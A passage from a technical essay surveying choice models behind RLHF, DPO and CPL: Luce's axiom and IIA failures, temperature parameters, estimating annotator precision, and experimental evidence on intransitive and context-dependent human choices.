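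This argument is about what an observer should assume, and it adds very little when there are only two options. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and the person gives up 0.27 on average, then the person must pick B 27% of the time. The constraint alone fixes both probabilities, so maximizing entropy has no effect. The logistic curve appears only if b is the same for every pair. A single constraint on the average shortfall over all pairs would make b the same, but Jeon and colleagues state their constraint for a single set of options.

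On larger menus, a constant ε conflicts with Luce's axiom. Suppose we add eight more options worth 0 and the person still gives up 0.27 on average. The person still chooses A 73% of the time, and each of the nine others 3% of the time. A is now about 24 times as likely as B, up from 2.7 times, so b has risen from 1 to 3.2. For b to stay at 1, the average loss would have to rise to 0.77.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but their conclusion depends on treating satisficing as a fixed average loss. A person who takes the first option above some threshold never picks one below it, whereas the Boltzmann formula gives every option a nonzero probability.

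### A cost on deliberation

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a costly change, from the probabilities p₀ with which a person would act out of habit to the probabilities p with which the person acts after some thought. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, that it is higher for less probable results, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one must then cost as much as halving the field three times. Only a logarithm behaves this way. A person who maximises expected utility U minus this cost will choose with probabilities

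$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\, \exp\left(b\, U(x)\right)$$

This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, with habit in place of the reference model and 1/b in place of β. If habit favours no option, the formula reduces to ordinary Boltzmann choice.

We need not assume that people solve this optimisation problem in their heads, which would be harder than finding the best option. Ortega and Braun suggest that a person searches at random until time runs out and keeps the best option found, with b standing for the number of draws. The analogy is loose because only the Boltzmann formula depends on how much better one option is than another. With two options, each equally likely on every draw, a person who draws three times misses the better one 12.5% of the time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Their theorem linking the search to the formula gives a close match only after many draws, when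 both put almost all the probability on the best option.

Ortega and Braun take a better mechanism for two options from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. This process produces the logistic curve, and a higher threshold makes decisions slower and b larger. It's a plausible account of how someone picks one of two replies, if evidence builds up in proportion to the reward gap.

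### Axioms for an agent

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asks what would justify the formula for an agent that makes a series of decisions. Standard expected utility theory values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, so if an agent picks at random between two actions worth 1 each, its situation should be worth 1. With an entropy bonus of weight α, it is worth 1 + 0.69α. Pitis reconciles the two by applying averaging only to randomness that the environment imposes and using a different set of axioms for the agent's own choices.

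One of those axioms, Policy IIA, requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the gap between their values Q. This is stronger than Luce's condition, because it fixes what the ratio depends on as well as what it ignores. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when the gap is d. Take three actions, where the first beats the second by d₁ and the second beats the third by d₂. Whatever the probabilities are,

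$$\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} \times \frac{\pi(a_2)}{\pi(a_3)} = \frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_3)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

If a gap of 1 makes one action three times as likely as another, a gap of 2 must make it nine times as likely, and a gap of 0.5 must make it about 1.73 times as likely. Pitis also requires better actions to have higher probabilities, which rules out erratic solutions and leaves only ψ(d) = exp(d/α), for some positive α. The policy is therefore proportional to exp(Q/α). This part of the proof goes back to Luce.

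It does not yet yield an entropy bonus, because it leaves open what having a choice is worth. For that Pitis introduces Value IIA, which requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if the action disappeared. The same rule must hold for menus of every size. If improving an action also never makes the agent worse off, the value of a state must take the form it has in CPL's derivation,

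$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

which equals the policy's average Q plus α times its entropy. Combined with the usual rule that Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, this gives the soft Bellman equation, on which maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rests.

Value IIA is a strong assumption, as Pitis acknowledges. If a choice is worth only the average value of what the agent picks, removing one of two equally good actions, or one of ten, doesn't change that value. But the actions' probabilities are 50% and 10%, and no single rule for computing an action's probability from the loss in value can give both figures when the loss is zero. The axiom therefore holds only if extra options have value even when they are no better than the rest. With α = 1, removing one of the two actions must lower the value by 0.69, and removing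 one of the ten must lower it by 0.11. This bonus for extra options also led CPL to predict a preference for the robot turning a key over the robot picking any of ten screws. Pitis assumes that choice has value and does not explain where that value comes from.

Pitis offers the axioms as prescriptions, and contrasts this with Luce's aim of modelling human choice. An engineer can build an agent that satisfies them, and Policy IIA has a practical benefit: adding an action does not change the relative odds of the existing ones. Epsilon-greedy, another common rule, lacks this property. For example, it might take the best action 90% of the time and pick at random from all the actions the other 10%. With two actions, the better one gets 95% and the other 5%. If a third action is added that is better than both, the original two get 3.3% each, even though one is still better than the other.

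None of this is evidence about annotators, and experiments have recorded people systematically violating Luce's axiom.

### Pairs cannot test the axiom

The step that forces the exponential form requires a choice among three actions at once. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, because all three ratios come from a single set of probabilities. An annotator who compares the actions in pairs makes three separate choices, whose probabilities need not satisfy this relation. Luce's axiom doesn't constrain choices between only two options, because it concerns the effect of other alternatives and there are none. As Pitis notes, any increasing function of the reward gap also satisfies Policy IIA in this two-option case.

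Comparisons across several pairs can still test the shape of the curve. If the probability of a preference depends only on the reward gap, the logistic curve is the only one for which odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the earlier example, where 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the logistic curve predicts that 88% prefer A to C. Thurstone's normal noise predicts 89%, and a third model that Yellott discusses, with exponential noise, predicts 86%. Telling 88% from 89% would take several thousand comparisons of A with C.

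The curves separate further out. After five such steps, the logistic curve gives odds of about 150 to 1 and the normal curve nearly 1,000 to 1. Such lopsided comparisons provide most of the information about which curve is right, but the favored option wins almost all of them.

Even a perfect logistic fit to pairwise choices would not establish IIA. Testing IIA requires offering people the same two options with and without a third.

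### Duplicates

Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1960. In the version that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) describe, a traveller can take a train, a red bus or a yellow bus. The traveller doesn't care about colour and is equally likely to choose either option from any pair. The Bradley–Terry model fits those choices perfectly by giving all three options equal rewards. When all three are available, it predicts that the traveller takes the train a third of the time. But a second bus gives the traveller no reason to abandon the train, so the sensible prediction is 50% for the train and 25% for each bus.

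The assumption of independent noise fails here because a traveller in the mood for one bus is in the mood for both. Ortega and Braun's model can avoid this problem because a new menu can change the habit probabilities p₀. If p₀ splits the buses' 50% between them, the train keeps its 50%. But if p₀ can change with each menu, the model rules out very little until someone explains how to set p₀.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that the same fault can reverse which answers a learned reward ranks higher. They took answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They told GPT-4, acting as the annotator, to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. The trained reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher when each query paired one answer from each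 model, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4.

The reversal happens because the three similar answers split their 70%, getting about 23% each, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. A model that assumes IIA must therefore assign the GPT-3.5 answer a higher reward. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it happens with people. Xu and colleagues find that, for ordinary reward learning and for DPO, the fault appears only when a query has three or more answers. The usual paired format avoids the problem but also produces no data that would reveal it.

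Duplicates also cause trouble when the exponential formula is used as a policy, because a language model's menu contains every string it could write. Suppose ten replies to the question about wine on a wool carpet are equally good. Nine tell the user in different words to blot the stain, and the tenth recommends a professional cleaner. A maximum-entropy policy gives each reply a probability of 10%, so it recommends blotting 90% of the time, although nobody judged blotting to be better advice. It would recommend the cleaner half the time only if that reply's reward were higher by α ln 9, or about 2.2α. Pitis uses a similar example, with ten paraphrases and one distinct reply.

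With a KL penalty, if all responses earn equal reward, the trained model keeps the reference model's probabilities, so blotting gets 90% only if it had 90% before. Whether the number of wordings distorts the result therefore depends on how the reference model divided its probability.

Without that protection, training on paired comparisons can also go wrong. Xu and colleagues analyse inclusive learning, a method that treats a reply's log-probability as its reward. For single replies, its comparison loss is the same as CPL's with α = 1. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer that can be worded in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be worded in 100 ways. The loss makes each wording of the popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. Added up over all wordings, the ratio is 15 to 100, so the popular answer appears only 13% of the time. The method also includes a KL penalty,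 but its influence fades as comparisons accumulate. Since longer answers usually allow more rewordings, Xu and colleagues expect a bias towards longer answers.

Economists have had alternatives to IIA for decades. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called it "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it. Pitis recommends McFadden's nested logit, which groups similar options and has a person choose a group, then an option within it. For the carpet replies, a parameter sets how much a group's size raises its chance of being chosen, and blotting's share can range from 90% down to 50%. Someone still has to decide which strings count as the same answer. Paired preferences won't settle that, because annotators split 50–50 both between two paraphrases and between two different answers they like equally.

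## How many temperatures are there, and which can the data reveal?

Both exponential formulas contain a number that sets how strongly probabilities respond to reward. Researchers often call such a number a temperature, by analogy with physics, where a higher temperature spreads particles more evenly over states of low and high energy. Training a model with DPO or CPL and then running it can involve four of these numbers.

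| Quantity | Who sets it | Where it acts | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice precision b | Nobody; it depends on the annotator and the task | People's comparisons | People pick the better option more reliably |
| KL coefficient β | The developer | RLHF and DPO training | The policy stays closer to the reference model |
| Entropy weight α | The developer | Maximum-entropy training, including CPL | The policy acts more randomly at each step |
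| Sampling temperature t | Whoever runs the finished model | Text generation | The model picks each token more randomly |

The usual notation makes the temperatures easy to mix up. Kaufmann and colleagues use β for choice precision, while Hejna and colleagues call α the temperature. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) call DPO's β an inverse temperature in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, although a larger β, like a higher temperature, makes the policy respond less to reward.

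Lowering β and lowering t both tend to make a model's answers less varied, but they can change the probability of a particular answer in opposite directions. In an earlier example, the reference model gave the worse of two replies nine times out of ten, the better reply's reward was higher by 1, and with β = 1 the trained policy gave the better reply 23% of the time. Halving β doubles the weight of the reward and raises the better reply's share to 45%. If β stays at 1 and each reply is a single token, setting t to 0.5 squares the odds between the replies, including the part that comes from the reference model, and the better reply's share falls to 8%. In longer replies, t changes the probabilities one token at a time, so its effect on a whole reply is harder to calculate.

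Rafailov and colleagues varied β and the sampling temperature separately. For film reviews, they trained DPO models with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. For Reddit summaries, they sampled from finished models at temperatures from 0 to 1. DPO's 61% win rate came at t = 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. PPO also did best at t = 0, but at high temperatures its win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model. The training was the same at every sampling temperature, so a comparison between two training methods can depend on the sampling temperature, which neither method sets.

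### What DPO fits when people choose with precision b

DPO's loss assumes that b = 1. Suppose people in fact choose with some other precision, the same for everyone and every prompt. The log-odds that they pick A over B are then b times the reward gap, while DPO's prediction for the same log-odds is β times the gap between the two log-ratios. Given enough comparisons and a network that can represent any policy, training makes the two equal for every pair:

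$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right] = b\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Dividing by β shows that each response's log-ratio must equal b r/β plus a constant for the prompt. Taking exponentials gives the policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{b\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ordinary RLHF gives the same result, because the reward model learns b times the reward and the policy objective then divides that product by β.

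Mohsin and colleagues prove the case b = 1. They score worked solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 1 and assume that preferences follow Bradley–Terry on those scores. Under that assumption, even a perfect solution would beat a worthless one only 73% of the time. But in their training pairs they always mark the higher-scoring solution as preferred, as an annotator with unlimited precision would. They also report that the trained model's implicit reward rises linearly with the score and take this as support for the theory, but any uniform, finite b would give a straight line, and only a slope of 1 would point to b = 1.

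b and r appear only as a product in the policy formula, as they do in the choice formula. If annotators pick A over B 90% of the time, the product of b and the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The gap could be 2.2 with b = 1, or 1 with b = 2.2, or 22 with b = 0.1. More comparisons would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate b from the reward gap.

*Preselection Bandits* (Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2020) states this for menus of any size. It studies systems such as search engines, which offer a user a short list to pick one item from. Each item has a positive utility v, and its weight in Luce's formula is v raised to the power γ, the user's "degree of preciseness". If we define reward r as the logarithm of v, the weight becomes exp(γr), so γ is the same quantity as b. Choices identify the weights once a convention fixes their overall scale, for example by setting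 the largest to 1. They do not identify v and γ separately, but they do identify v if an analyst fixes γ. The paper makes this point in a brief remark rather than a theorem, and it is easy to check. Weights in the ratio 9 to 1 could come from utilities in the ratio 9 to 1 with γ = 1, or 3 to 1 with γ = 2.

The ambiguity matters in Bengs and Hüllermeier's setting because the system tries to maximise the average utility of the item the user picks. In one of their examples, five items have utilities of 1, 0.68, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.17. For a user with γ = 1, the best list of three contains the two best items and the worst one, because the user seldom picks the worst item instead of the best. A user with γ = 0.05 picks almost at random, so the best list is the top three items. Bengs and Hüllermeier leave the designer to set γ.

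For DPO, a uniform error in b is much less of a problem. If the developer wants a policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/0.1) and people choose with b = 2, setting β to 0.2 produces exactly that policy. The developer can find this setting without knowing b, by training with several values of β and keeping the model that gives the best answers. Rafailov and colleagues tried values spanning a factor of 100, so a search over that range could correct for quite a large error.

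The choice of α matters more in CPL, because it also affects the model's predictions about people's preferences. In the earlier example of two clips of perfect behaviour, CPL predicted that 76% of people would prefer the robot turning a key to the robot picking any of ten screws when α = 0.1, and it predicts 91% when α = 0.2. Comparisons between clips that start in different states therefore carry some information about α, if CPL's account of human choice is right. Comparisons can't reveal β in the same way, because a DPO model with an unrestricted network can fit the same preferences at any β by adopting a different policy.

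### Two sets of probabilities in one model

A DPO model contains both a prediction of what people prefer and a distribution over what it will write, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose annotators pick A over B 90% of the time, the reference model gives both replies the same probability, and β is 0.1. If DPO fits the comparisons perfectly, it correctly predicts a 90% preference for A, which is odds of 9 to 1. But its policy has odds of 9 to the power 1/β, or 9¹⁰, which is about 3.5 billion to 1 and far more lopsided than the choices of any annotator or group of annotators.

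The difference comes from β. To recover a predicted preference from a policy, one divides the policy's odds by the reference model's odds and raises the result to the power β. Someone who has only the finished model can't do this, because they have neither the reference odds nor β. If the division gives 3.5 billion to 1, the predicted preference is 90% if β was 0.1, but only 55% if β was 0.01.

One can also think of people's comparisons as samples from a hidden distribution over responses, proportional to exp(b r), which gives how often they would choose each response if they could pick from every possible response at once and obeyed Luce's axiom. DPO's policy is the reference model multiplied by this distribution raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives all responses equal probability, the policy reproduces people's choice frequencies. *A density estimation perspective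 on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats preference training in these terms and describes a different loss, whose result is a weighted geometric average of the initial model and the annotators' distribution. With equal weights and an initial model that gives two responses equal probability, a 90–10 preference would give a policy with odds of 3 to 1, compared with the annotators' 9 to 1.

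Neither result is an error in itself. A developer who wants the best answer every time may be happy with odds of 3.5 billion to 1, as long as the 90% preference reflects a real difference in quality. If it reflects a difference of opinion, the same odds mean that the policy almost never gives the answer the other 10% prefer.

### Precision that varies

Tuning β corrects an error in b only if the error is the same everywhere. For example, two prompts might each have two replies that differ in true reward by 1. If annotators judge the first prompt carefully and pick the better reply 90% of the time, b is 2.2. If they judge the second in haste and pick the better reply 60% of the time, b is 0.41. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO's policy has odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 for the better reply on the first prompt and 58 to 1 on the second, even though the difference in true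 reward is the same.

No single value of β fixes this. Raising β to 0.54 lowers the odds on the careful prompt to 58 to 1, but it also lowers the odds on the hasty prompt to about 2 to 1. At every β, the log-odds on the careful prompt are 5.4 times those on the hasty one. A developer could use a different β for each prompt, but would first have to know which prompts the annotators had rushed.

If the reference model gave both replies equal probability, the difference would be hard to notice, because even at odds of 58 to 1 the trained model gives the better reply 98% of the time. But if the reference model favoured the worse reply by 1,000 to 1 on both prompts, the trained model would give the better reply almost always on the careful prompt but only about 5% of the time on the hasty one. Haste therefore leaves the reference model's preferences in place, especially where they most needed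 correction.

Annotators can also differ in temperature, and their pooled choices can then deviate from the Bradley–Terry model even if each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose two annotators share the same rewards, but on a pair with a reward gap of 1, one picks the better reply 90% of the time and the other 60%. If they label equally often, the pooled rate is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. For a pair with twice the gap, Bradley–Terry then predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The two annotators' actual rates on that pair are 99% and 69%, which average to 84%.

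Different kinds of feedback raise the same problem. Besides comparing two clips, a person can stop a robot partway through a task or correct its movements, and Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as Boltzmann-rational choices from different sets of options. This makes them easy to combine in one reward model, but people may be much more precise when they compare than when they correct. A model with a single b for all feedback gives too much weight to the noisier kind and too little to the more precise kind. Kaufmann and colleagues describe simulations and user studies in which estimating a separate precision for each kind of feedback improved learning and helped choose which kind to ask for.

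### Ways to measure b

The most direct way to measure b is to have people choose between options whose rewards the researcher already knows. In a game, one move might be worth 10 points and another 8. If players pick the better move 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and the reward gap is 2 points, so b is 0.5 per point. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers have estimated precision from calibration tasks of this kind, but they consider this approach infeasible for most tasks because preference-based training lacks a known reward.

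The result is also hard to apply to other tasks. Replies about wine stains have no points, so a precision of 0.5 per point can't be applied to them until someone puts both tasks on a common scale. Someone who compares moves carefully may also not check a chatbot's facts with the same care. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that fatigue might change precision during a labelling session, in which case a calibration at the start would soon be out of date.

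Another option is to ask for the same judgment more than once. If an annotator sees the same pair on ten different days and picks A nine times, we have an estimate of b times the gap for that person and that pair. Repetition doesn't separate the two factors, but it does help to separate noise from disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which people with opposed preferences produce pooled comparisons with exactly the same distribution as comparisons from people who are indifferent. Asking each person twice would tell them apart, because the opposed people would repeat their answers and the indifferent people often would not. (They would have to have forgotten their first answers.)

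Agreement between annotators is cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a rate of about 73% among screened annotators in a project that trained a language model to follow instructions. If all annotators had the same rewards and all pairs were equally difficult, that rate would mean each annotator picked the better reply 84% of the time, and b times the reward gap would be about 1.65. But the same rate would also result if annotators agreed 96% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half.

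Repeated judgments become more useful when different people judge the same pairs. If two annotators have the same reward gap for a pair, but one splits 90–10 and the other 60–40, the gap cancels and the first annotator's b must be 5.4 times the second's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to estimate the rewards and the ratios of annotators' precisions together from choices alone, without a calibration task. Its method outperformed the usual assumption of equal precision in an experiment that trained an agent on people's advice about actions.

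A developer needs only the ratios to correct for differences between annotators, since tuning β can set the overall level. But the method assumes that all annotators share the same rewards, which is its weak point. In a group that reliably prefers short answers, an annotator who reliably prefers bulleted ones would look imprecise, and the method would give them less weight even though their choices are consistent.

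Response times offer a way to separate b from the reward gap for a single person. In the evidence-gathering model that Ortega and Braun borrow from psychology, let v be the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option, and let a be the distance to either threshold. If the noise has unit size and P is the chance of picking the better option, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 2av, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\,(2P - 1)$$

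Choices alone reveal only the product of the threshold a and the drift v, but choices and decision times together reveal both. For example, a developer who saw only the choices could not tell whether a split was 60–40 instead of 90–10 because of haste, which lowers the threshold, or because of a smaller reward gap, which slows the drift. With the lower threshold and the same drift, the average decision takes about a twenty-second of the time it takes at 90–10. With the slower drift and the same threshold, it takes about 35% longer.

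This still leaves an ambiguity, because the drift rate is a product of the reward gap and the person's skill at noticing it. An expert and a novice with the same threshold would drift at different rates on the same pair. The formula is also hard to apply to chatbot replies, because it covers only the time annotators take to decide, and they probably spend most of their time reading.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of response times instead of their exact values. It assumes only that faster answers tend to mean stronger preferences. Because some people are faster than others at everything, it ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest only within a group, such as the answers of one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster comparisons in each group. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary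 Bradley–Terry training to do equally well, and a control with shuffled response times showed that the gain came from the information in the times.

Ranking preferences by strength helps estimate the relative sizes of reward gaps, but it doesn't determine their overall scale, so it doesn't determine b either. It can also go wrong in the careful-and-hasty example. If the same annotator judged both prompts, the method would treat the hasty answers as stronger preferences because they were faster. The developer could avoid this by grouping answers by session as well as by annotator, if the haste lasted for whole sessions. The published tests can't show how often this error would occur with real annotators, because their response times were simulated and the language-model experiments measured strength by agreement between annotators.

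## Do people's choices follow the logistic pattern?

Psychologists and economists have tested the logistic formula mostly on gambles for small sums, because a gamble has exact prizes and probabilities. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people the same simple bets many times at different prizes. As Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers recount in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006), people accepted more often as the prize grew, along a smooth S-shaped curve rather than with an abrupt switch from refusing to accepting. Psychologists get similar curves when people judge loudness or weight.

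People also change their answer roughly 25% of the time when they see the same pair of gambles twice and the gambles have about the same average payout. Someone who picked their favourite 85% of the time, independently on each occasion, would change their answer about as often. The economist John Hey had 53 people make the same 100 choices in each of five sessions and paid them according to the results. They changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two, and everyone changed at least one choice between the first two.

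People make fewer errors and choose faster as the gap in value between two options grows. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) traces both findings to perception experiments more than a century old and cites recent studies that confirm them for economic choices. So the logistic model correctly treats choices as probabilistic and errors as more common when the options are close in value, but many other curves have these properties too.

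### Logistic or normal?

When Thurstone's normal curve is scaled to fit the logistic curve as closely as possible, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, so telling them apart takes thousands of choices or very large reward gaps. At the largest gap in the earlier example, five steps of 73% each, the logistic curve predicts that people pick the worse option 0.67% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 0.10%. But if people also click at random on one trial in a hundred, the normal curve's prediction rises to 0.60%, so an experimenter would have to know the rate of random clicks very accurately to tell which curve was right.

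For most purposes, which of the two models is used matters less than their shared assumption that only the reward gap affects what people choose. Experiments have found errors in that assumption that are much larger than the difference between the models.

### Preferences that run in a circle

If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, both curves require A to beat C more than half the time. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to produce exceptions. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning fell as the prize rose, from an 11/24 chance of $22.40 to a 7/24 chance of $28 (in 2007 dollars). Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, so a person may ignore that difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so the same person may choose the one with the better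 chance of winning, which makes their preferences circular.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed prone to cyclic choices. Each then chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, and he reported significant cycles for five of the eight students. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test and could confirm cycles for only one student.

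Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, raise a more basic objection. They imagine a professor choosing between two places to meet a student. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearer to that day's classroom. Over the term, she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two times in three. These choices form a cycle, even though she ranks the three places consistently on any given day.

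They therefore propose a different test. Whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. For someone who always chooses by some ranking, even one that changes from day to day, this implies

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

The professor's choices pass the test, with a total of one. To pass, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students clearly fails. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets failed, both from the same student. In simulations, the test caught 77%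 of randomly chosen patterns that break the rule.

These results support the view that people are consistent, but they don't show that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The professor passes the test, yet no set of rewards in that model can reproduce her choices. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three places the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, even though she never makes a mistake.

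Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also disputes the test's assumption that a person draws a ranking afresh for each choice. A more direct challenge comes from Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), who reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications in *Violations of transitive preference*. They fitted models in which a person compares two gambles on prize and on chance separately, then weighs one difference against the other. Three of the replications, with 77 participants in total, had not screened people for a tendency to cycle. For 31 of the 77, the best-supported model predicts cycles, and for 19 of those 31 it also breaks the rule that the professor obeys. The share of participants whose best-supported model predicts cycles ranged from four of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students to 16 of 30 participants in another study.

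Ranyard and colleagues also used people's choices in one part of an experiment to predict whose choices would form cycles in another. Of the 29 people they expected to show cycles, 20 did, compared with five of the other 31. Random errors would not make cycles predictable.

Response times can help show whether cycles come from noise. Cycles caused by noise should include slow choices, because people are slowest and least reliable when they are nearly indifferent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examined two data sets, one of which Ranyard and colleagues also reanalyzed. In one, 54% of the cycles consisted entirely of choices that were fast for that person, and in the other, 90% did. They also developed a stricter test. If a person picked A more often than B within every possible cutoff on response time, then no distribution of noise can make B the preferred option, provided that stronger preferences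 produce faster choices. An earlier version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* reports that 19% and 14% of the loops that could be tested this way were real cycles.

Researchers chose all these gambles because they might produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which cycles could even be the most common pattern. They drew on a paradox that three lotteries can illustrate, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9; the second pays $1, $6 or $8; and the third pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but the first is more likely than not to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

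On more ordinary questions, cycles seem much rarer. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports a study in which 94 university students compared the importance of motives in pairs, with "equally important" as a third option. On average, 4% of each student's sets of three motives were inconsistent, compared with 52% for someone answering at random, and about 60% of the students had no inconsistencies.

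### Gaps that do not add up

Choices can violate the logistic model without forming a cycle. Under the model, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of the two margins, because the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. A model based on the normal curve implies the same. Rieskamp and colleagues cite experiments that found violations of this rule in 25% of triples for cash gambles, 26% for gambles with cigarettes as prizes, and 46% when people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour.

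Those percentages are hard to interpret, because sampling error also produces exceptions. If people were indifferent among all three options, about 75% of triples would break the rule by chance. A pattern that researchers can predict from the options is better evidence. Mellers and colleagues used three gambles with nearly equal average payouts: A is a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. The logistic model then predicts that they prefer A to C 79% of the time, but the figure was 51%. (The researchers had asked how strongly people preferred each gamble, and the review converted those ratings to percentages.)

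The likely reason is that B and C offer similar chances of winning, so the difference between their prizes stands out, which exaggerates B's advantage over C. Even with the best choice of rewards, the Bradley–Terry model is off by about ten points on each pair, and it ranks B slightly ahead of A.

### Adding a third option

The duplicate-bus example showed one way independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

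People can also become more likely to choose an option when it is a compromise between two extremes. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson asked people to choose among cameras that were cheap and basic, expensive and good, or in between. People were roughly indifferent between any two cameras, so the logistic model predicts that they would choose each about a third of the time when offered all three. Instead, they chose the middle camera more often than either of the others. Rieskamp and colleagues show that one well-known psychological theory explains the similarity effect but not the compromise effect, and that another does the reverse.

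The attraction effect challenges more than the logistic model. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a decoy that was clearly worse than one of two existing options but not clearly worse than the other. The option that was clearly better than the decoy became more popular. If people pick the option with the highest value plus noise, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular, whatever the noise distribution. So if the effect is real, replacing Gumbel noise with another distribution cannot explain it.

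It is less clear how often the effect occurs outside the laboratory. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described the products, but mostly did not find it when people saw pictures of the products or tried them. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only if people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. That seems reasonable, but it limits the effect to fewer situations than its fame suggests.

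### One precision per person?

In the simplest version of the model, each person has a single b. In an experiment by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, either a one-cent loss or a one-cent gain. The experiment used two gambles that both averaged zero, but the results of one typically varied by about 5 cents and those of the other by about 50.

| Gamble | Chosen over a sure loss of 1 cent | Chosen over a sure gain of 1 cent |
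|---|---|---|
| Varies by about 5 cents | 75% | 30% |
| Varies by about 50 cents | 56% | 50% |

Replacing the sure loss with the sure gain changes the reward gap by the same amount for both gambles, so with a single b it should also change the log-odds by the same amount. But it changed them by 1.95 for the steadier gamble and 0.24 for the wilder one. The same people were about eight times as precise when comparing the sure amounts with the steadier gamble as with the wilder one, whatever rewards one assigns to the gambles.

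Busemeyer and James Townsend explain this by dividing the gap in value by how much the difference between the options varies. A 2-cent gap is easy to notice when the difference varies by 5 cents and hard to notice when it varies by 50. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a broad family of models like this, in which the choice depends on the utility gap divided by a measure of distance between the options. It proves that the family has a single testable implication, a weaker form of transitivity. Roughly, if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they must choose A over C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. The figures for the three gambles above violate even this weaker rule, since 51% is less than 59%. Letting precision vary by pair therefore explains Busemeyer's result but not the result for the three gambles.

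Precision may also depend on the stakes. If b is constant and people value money in proportion to its amount, multiplying every prize by ten has the same effect as multiplying b by ten, so people should make far fewer mistakes. Bruner notes in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (2008) that a rival model, contextual utility, does not predict this, because it measures the gap relative to the range of outcomes in the pair.

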